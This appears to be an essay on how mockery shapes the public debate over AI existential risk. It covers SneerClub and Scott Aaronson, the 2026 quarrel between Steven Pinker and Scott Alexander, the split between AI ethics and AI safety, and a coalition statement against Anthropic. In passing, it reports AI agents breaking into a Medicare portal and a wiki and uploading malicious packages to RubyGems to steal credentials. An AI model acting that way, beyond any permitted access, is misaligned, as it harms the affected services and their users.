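Aaronson found SneerClub through a link from Scott Alexander and learned that he was a regular target there. In *Not the critic who counts*, he compared the forum to a blog called "Stop Timothy Gowers! !!!", written by someone who thought Gowers, a celebrated mathematician, was a danger to mathematics. The blogger constantly complained about unworthy colleagues but never explained any of the mathematics he loved. Aaronson saw the same gap at SneerClub. He had expected its members to set aside their contempt for Yudkowsky and Bostrom now and then and ask whether minds vastly smarter than ours are possible and, if not, what rules them out, but he wrote that this "never happens".

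He decided that SneerClub would mock anyone on its list even for saying it was a nice day outside. He found this "liberating", because there is no point in trying to appease people who will mock you whatever you do.

His reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose a forum mocks a target's foolish claims with probability *f* and his sensible ones with probability *s*. When it mocks a claim, a reader should multiply the odds that the claim is foolish by *f*/*s*. If the forum mocks nearly everything, *f* and *s* are both close to 1, so the odds barely change. But this calculation uses only the fact that the forum mocked the claim. A joke may also contain an argument, which a reader can check no matter who makes it.

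SneerClub's members did sometimes argue about AI. One suggested that intelligence might be a bundle of trade-offs. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in 2022, and Aaronson debated it with him. Pinker was famous as well as polite, so courtesy may not fully explain why he got a different response.

Eli Schiff disagreed with most of what he read on SneerClub but still objected to Aaronson's post. He argued that criticism doesn't have to help the person it criticises, that satire has always used mockery, and that the post was itself a sneer. Aaronson answered that he welcomed harsh criticism of ideas, and that people who criticise a field seriously tend to find its members so eager to talk that they end up joining it, as he had with the rationalists. If he is right, the most thoughtful critics gradually join the field, and those still outside look more and more like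 mere sneerers.

Others attributed the mockery to envy or concern about status. One of Aaronson's commenters blamed jealousy. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky described an urge to slap down anyone who claims more status than others think he has earned. Some critics surely feel this urge, but they can still be right. The former psychology student joined SneerClub because LessWrong presented textbook ideas as discoveries. That complaint was about scholarship, and anyone with the textbooks could check it.

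Roman Yampolskiy's 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism* compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for their causes and suggests ways to reduce them. This approach might be useful once the evidence has settled a question, but while experts still disagree, it treats people who may be right as a problem to solve.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, people argued more about motives. Twitter users accused those who warned about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist causes, or for the AI companies themselves. Johnston (2026), who runs a campaign group called the Midas Project, replied in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were spreading these accusations for their own reasons. He conceded that well-funded organisations were also promoting the warnings. Knowing who funds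 a campaign helps readers decide how far to trust its factual claims, but not whether licensing AI would protect the largest companies from competition, as some of the same critics argued.

This habit hurt the field most clearly in its arguments about politics. Aaronson made fun of people who saw rationalists arguing with neoreactionaries and concluded that the rationalists must be secret neoreactionaries. That inference is silly, but a better complaint lay behind it. The commenter who gave up arguing with white nationalists in Slate Star Codex's culture war thread had seen a real failure of moderation. Someone who knew the complaint only from SneerClub's jokes could easily have missed that failure.

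The criticism that the Singularity Institute ignored outsiders was better received. When Karnofsky made it politely, the institute's director largely agreed. But Karnofsky also had influence over donors, so his politeness may not be why the director listened.

### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

David Futrelle, writing in the progressive magazine *The Nation*, thought the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 called for fear and aggressive regulation. In his title, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), he called his opponents "deniers." The word recalls people who deny climate change or the Holocaust, and it implies that his opponents reject plain facts in bad faith.

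The word doesn't fit many of the sceptics. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, accepted that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal, but he thought this showed an ordinary security danger, which the AI companies were making worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), discussed what the incidents had and hadn't shown and where he saw real risks. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation after Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible". All three took some danger from AI seriously, but they disagreed with Futrelle about what kind.

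Other people saw a sales pitch, which is the charge Alexander set out to answer in October. Anyone who already believes this can dismiss almost any incident a company reports, because a frightening story is no evidence of danger if the company would have published it whether or not its product was dangerous.

But some of the news did not come from the companies. Futrelle notes that Reuters was the first to report that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German wiki. Independent researchers discovered another attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. They said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords and other credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been on RubyGems but insisted that what they did was "benign". A company trying to advertise its product by frightening people would hardly let Reuters break the story, or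 play down an attack that somebody else had found. People who still call these incidents marketing are giving a theory about motives more weight than the facts.

Critics also judged the warnings by the people who gave them. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, begins with Coxon's resignation and then recounts the history of the rationalist community, which Duncan accuses of fostering abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy. Duncan argues that this history matters now that former members want the public's trust. It is relevant to someone's estimate of the chance of extinction, because readers have to rely on that person's judgement, but much less relevant to a break-in that the victim and outside investigators can examine.

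Sceptics can show they aren't entrenched by saying beforehand what sort of incident would change their minds. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar demand of the other side. They complained that people kept telling them their work at the AI company Mechanize would destroy the world, but that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text for them to answer.

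Someone who liked their essay copied it to the EA Forum, where one reader replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated it. The reader linked to his entry on "logical rudeness", meaning ways of dodging an argument, such as insisting that only one kind of evidence counts. That is a fair reply to anyone who refuses to consider theoretical arguments at all, but it also lets a reader dismiss a civil criticism as a known fault without saying what evidence would count against the prediction of doom.

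### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress, Pinker was sceptical of predictions that AI would destroy humanity. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Émile Torres, who had not yet turned against the movement, accused Pinker of quoting at least two scholars completely out of context and of fighting "a small village of straw men".

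Torres also criticised the book in the online magazine *Salon*. Pinker replied in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). The email opened by describing Torres as someone "trying to make a career out of" such warnings. But a reader can check whether a quotation is out of context without knowing Torres's motives. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* thought the critique was excellent but not charitable enough to work in public. The commenter guessed that Pinker was "(mostly) on our side" and would be open to a friendlier conversation.

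Pinker also had friendlier conversations. In 2022 he discussed the language model GPT-3 by email with Aaronson, Alexander, Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson called it a privilege to take part. He and Alexander were more impressed by what GPT-3 could do, while the others were more struck by its blunders.

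Four years later the argument was much angrier. On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. In another post he said Pinker had made or spread claims that people feared AI because they were male and that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the challenge to debate, comparing it to a duel and saying he would fire into the ground. He argued that debates reward clever put-downs, reduce a complicated question to two sides and depend on who is in the audience. He apologised for any accidental offence, praised Alexander's integrity and said he had never called him names. But he stood by his view that most doomer scenarios were "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, and told Alexander not to confuse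 an attack on an idea with an attack on a person.

This distinction is right in principle, but it is harder to maintain when the person has co-written one of the best-known scenarios, as Alexander had with *AI 2027*. Pinker had also picked the easiest example to laugh at.

The letter then set out four arguments. The first was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise until it becomes perfect knowledge. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

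In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates were bad for finding the truth and said he had proposed one only because California law prohibits duels. He called Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagined reading it back to him on stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after every sentence. He promised to answer the four arguments before "directly impugning your honor".

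His answer to the first argument uses the ordinary sense of "intelligent" and needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, he wrote, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. Progress will level off eventually, but nobody has given a good reason for it to do so just below the human level. If it doesn't, machines will at some point be smarter than people.

Alexander also went through Pinker's record, saying that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022, after Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two, Alexander predicted that later models would get past such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted they would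 "improve exponentially". By 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander defended the idea of general intelligence by citing research on people, rats, primates and birds, in which individuals or species that do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. He wrote that AI systems follow the same pattern, and that the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

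This is a strong reply to the claim that AI will stay good at some things and bad at others. Failed forecasts about chatbots don't settle Pinker's separate point about observation and experiment. If an AI had to run slow experiments before it could build a weapon, people would have more time to notice, however clever the AI was. That was also titotal's objection to diamondoid bacteria.

Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and named the opening section after Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?". He quoted the ending of *AI 2027* in which the AI kills almost everyone, and compared it to a comic Tom Lehrer song about nuclear war. He noted that Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from one in five to one in three, which made extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

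Pinker then pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away and that "AI 2027" had called it the most likely year, though he added that the median dates were later. A reader could easily conclude that the scenario had humanity dying in 2027. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI attacks in mid-2030, and 2027 is the year AI takes over AI research.

| Text | Argument | Mockery and character |
|---|---|---|
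| Alexander's posts, 20 September | Offers to debate in public | Accuses Pinker of "every other dirty attack he can think of" |
| Pinker's letter, 26 September | Criticises debates and disputes the idea of intelligence as a single quantity | Apologises and praises Alexander, but calls most doomer scenarios "preposterous" |
| Alexander's reply, 6 October | Cites AI's progress, Pinker's forecasts and research on general intelligence | Jokes about a duel and calls Pinker's writing "dishonorable" |
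| Pinker's essay, 23 November | Describes *AI 2027* and Alexander's estimates | Compares them to a comic song and to Rubio's chances |

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a comic review of the quarrel, written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, that awards Pinker victory by two and a half points to one. It quotes Pinker dismissing Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points" and calling concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". It also reports a substantive disagreement. Pinker thinks people are protected because they supply the chips and electricity AI depends on, while Alexander expects them to hand over the power this gives them.

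According to Robbins, though, both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. She is joking and simplifying, since she also says Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research failed. But if she is even roughly right, they were much angrier with each other than their policy differences would explain.

Mockery did not end the argument between Alexander and Pinker. Alexander wrote his reply because Pinker's posts had annoyed him, and it contains the most detailed reasoning of the exchange. But both men also spent a lot of space on honour, insults and who had started it, so readers had to look among the jokes for an answer to whether an AI could get by without human help.

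### AI ethics and AI safety

The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety has lasted longer and involved more people. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but many people working on AI policy attacked it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute as a sign of a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those most concerned about the future risks of powerful systems.

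A conflict based on identity can outlast the disagreement that started it. Once researchers see themselves as members of one camp, agreeing with the other can feel disloyal, even over something both camps want, such as independent testing of AI models. Each side also had an insulting view of the other. Many ethics researchers saw people in AI safety as rich men frightened by science fiction, and people in AI safety could dismiss ethics researchers as too busy with politics to notice the larger danger.

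The two camps also publish separately. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom at major machine learning conferences. They found that most collaboration takes place within ethics or within safety, and that a small number of papers provide most of the links between the two.

Such a map can't show that mockery caused the separation. Researchers who measure bias in hiring software and researchers who test whether a model deceives its makers use different methods and often have different funders, so they would probably write few papers together even if they liked each other. But with so few links, a researcher may know the other camp mainly through its worst posts on social media.

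Some groups outside universities have managed to work together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping people in charge of AI. Its supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, along with the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Unions and churches had taken little part in the earlier quarrel, so they had less resentment to overcome.

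### What the two sides disagree about

Hostile people often assume that their opponents have different values or won't accept the facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this assumption in *Why They Disagree*, using the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists and technologists. They used AI models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes dating from April 2018 to March 2026. They labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value.

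They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and had the models identify where the two arguments diverged. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of these pairs, compared with only 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about AI and human relationships.

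If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally, each kind's share of the disagreements would match its share of the premises. It didn't:

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

A root disagreement is one that would remain even if the pair settled all their others. The optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about how AI will develop and what effects it will have. Definitions make up the rest of each column.

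For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy can disagree about AI risk without either being stupid or wicked. They agree about what AI can do now, and both think human extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with many good systems available to stop the bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks a failure could be impossible to recover from, so the usual cycle of attack and defence wouldn't apply.

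The study has limits. People who accept a long, friendly interview are probably more thoughtful than people who argue on X. Koçak and colleagues studied only what guests said, not what they privately believed, and used AI models to supply many of the unstated premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments the models extracted and were both satisfied with 196.

Mockery is probably not the main reason the two sides disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, although that is a common explanation. In one project, researchers brought opposing experts on AI risk together for months of polite, structured discussion, but their views hardly moved closer. The experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

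Mockery may still make the disagreement harder to resolve. New evidence can settle a forecast and research can test a claim about causes, but Koçak and colleagues warn that these disagreements could harden into conflicts over identity and values, where evidence helps much less. Calling someone a "denier" or dismissing every warning as marketing pushes the disagreement in that direction, because both are judgments about a person's character.

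### People who changed their minds or joined forces

Some people have changed their minds despite the hostility, without their opponents shaming them into it. Hofstadter, who had focused on GPT-3's blunders in 2022, said in an interview the next year that AI's progress had shaken his deepest beliefs and terrified him. Karnofsky's views had shifted similarly a decade earlier, after he talked to AI researchers and watched the field change.

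Others have moved in the opposite direction. The political commentator Richard Hanania discussed the limits of intelligence with Pinker by email and interviewed Robin Hanson, another sceptic. He said in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that these conversations had shifted his views "quite a bit". He already knew both men personally, which probably made it easier for him to listen.

The largest truce came on November 18, 2026, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company is "not a safe AI company". Pinker signed it, as did the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Other signatories included Soares, Marcus, Leahy, Yampolskiy, Krueger, Huw Price and Guillaume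 Verdon, who helped start e/acc. Torres also signed, though Pinker had questioned Torres's motives seven years earlier in his reply to the *Salon* article.

Constantin (2026) observed in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said much the same in a statement, but added that they all saw the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. His organisation accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its promise to pause on its own if necessary, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. That autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that AI companies should slow down together.

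People could sign this statement for very different reasons. The announcement, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the coalition was challenging the company's "safety branding", which a signatory can object to even if they find extinction scenarios absurd. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) emphasizes the technology, and a signatory who expects extinction can object to the race.

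People who had spent years ridiculing one another could still sign the same criticism, at least when it was aimed at someone else. But their signatures don't show that anyone had changed his mind about extinction. Pinker's essay mocking *AI 2027* came out five days after the statement.
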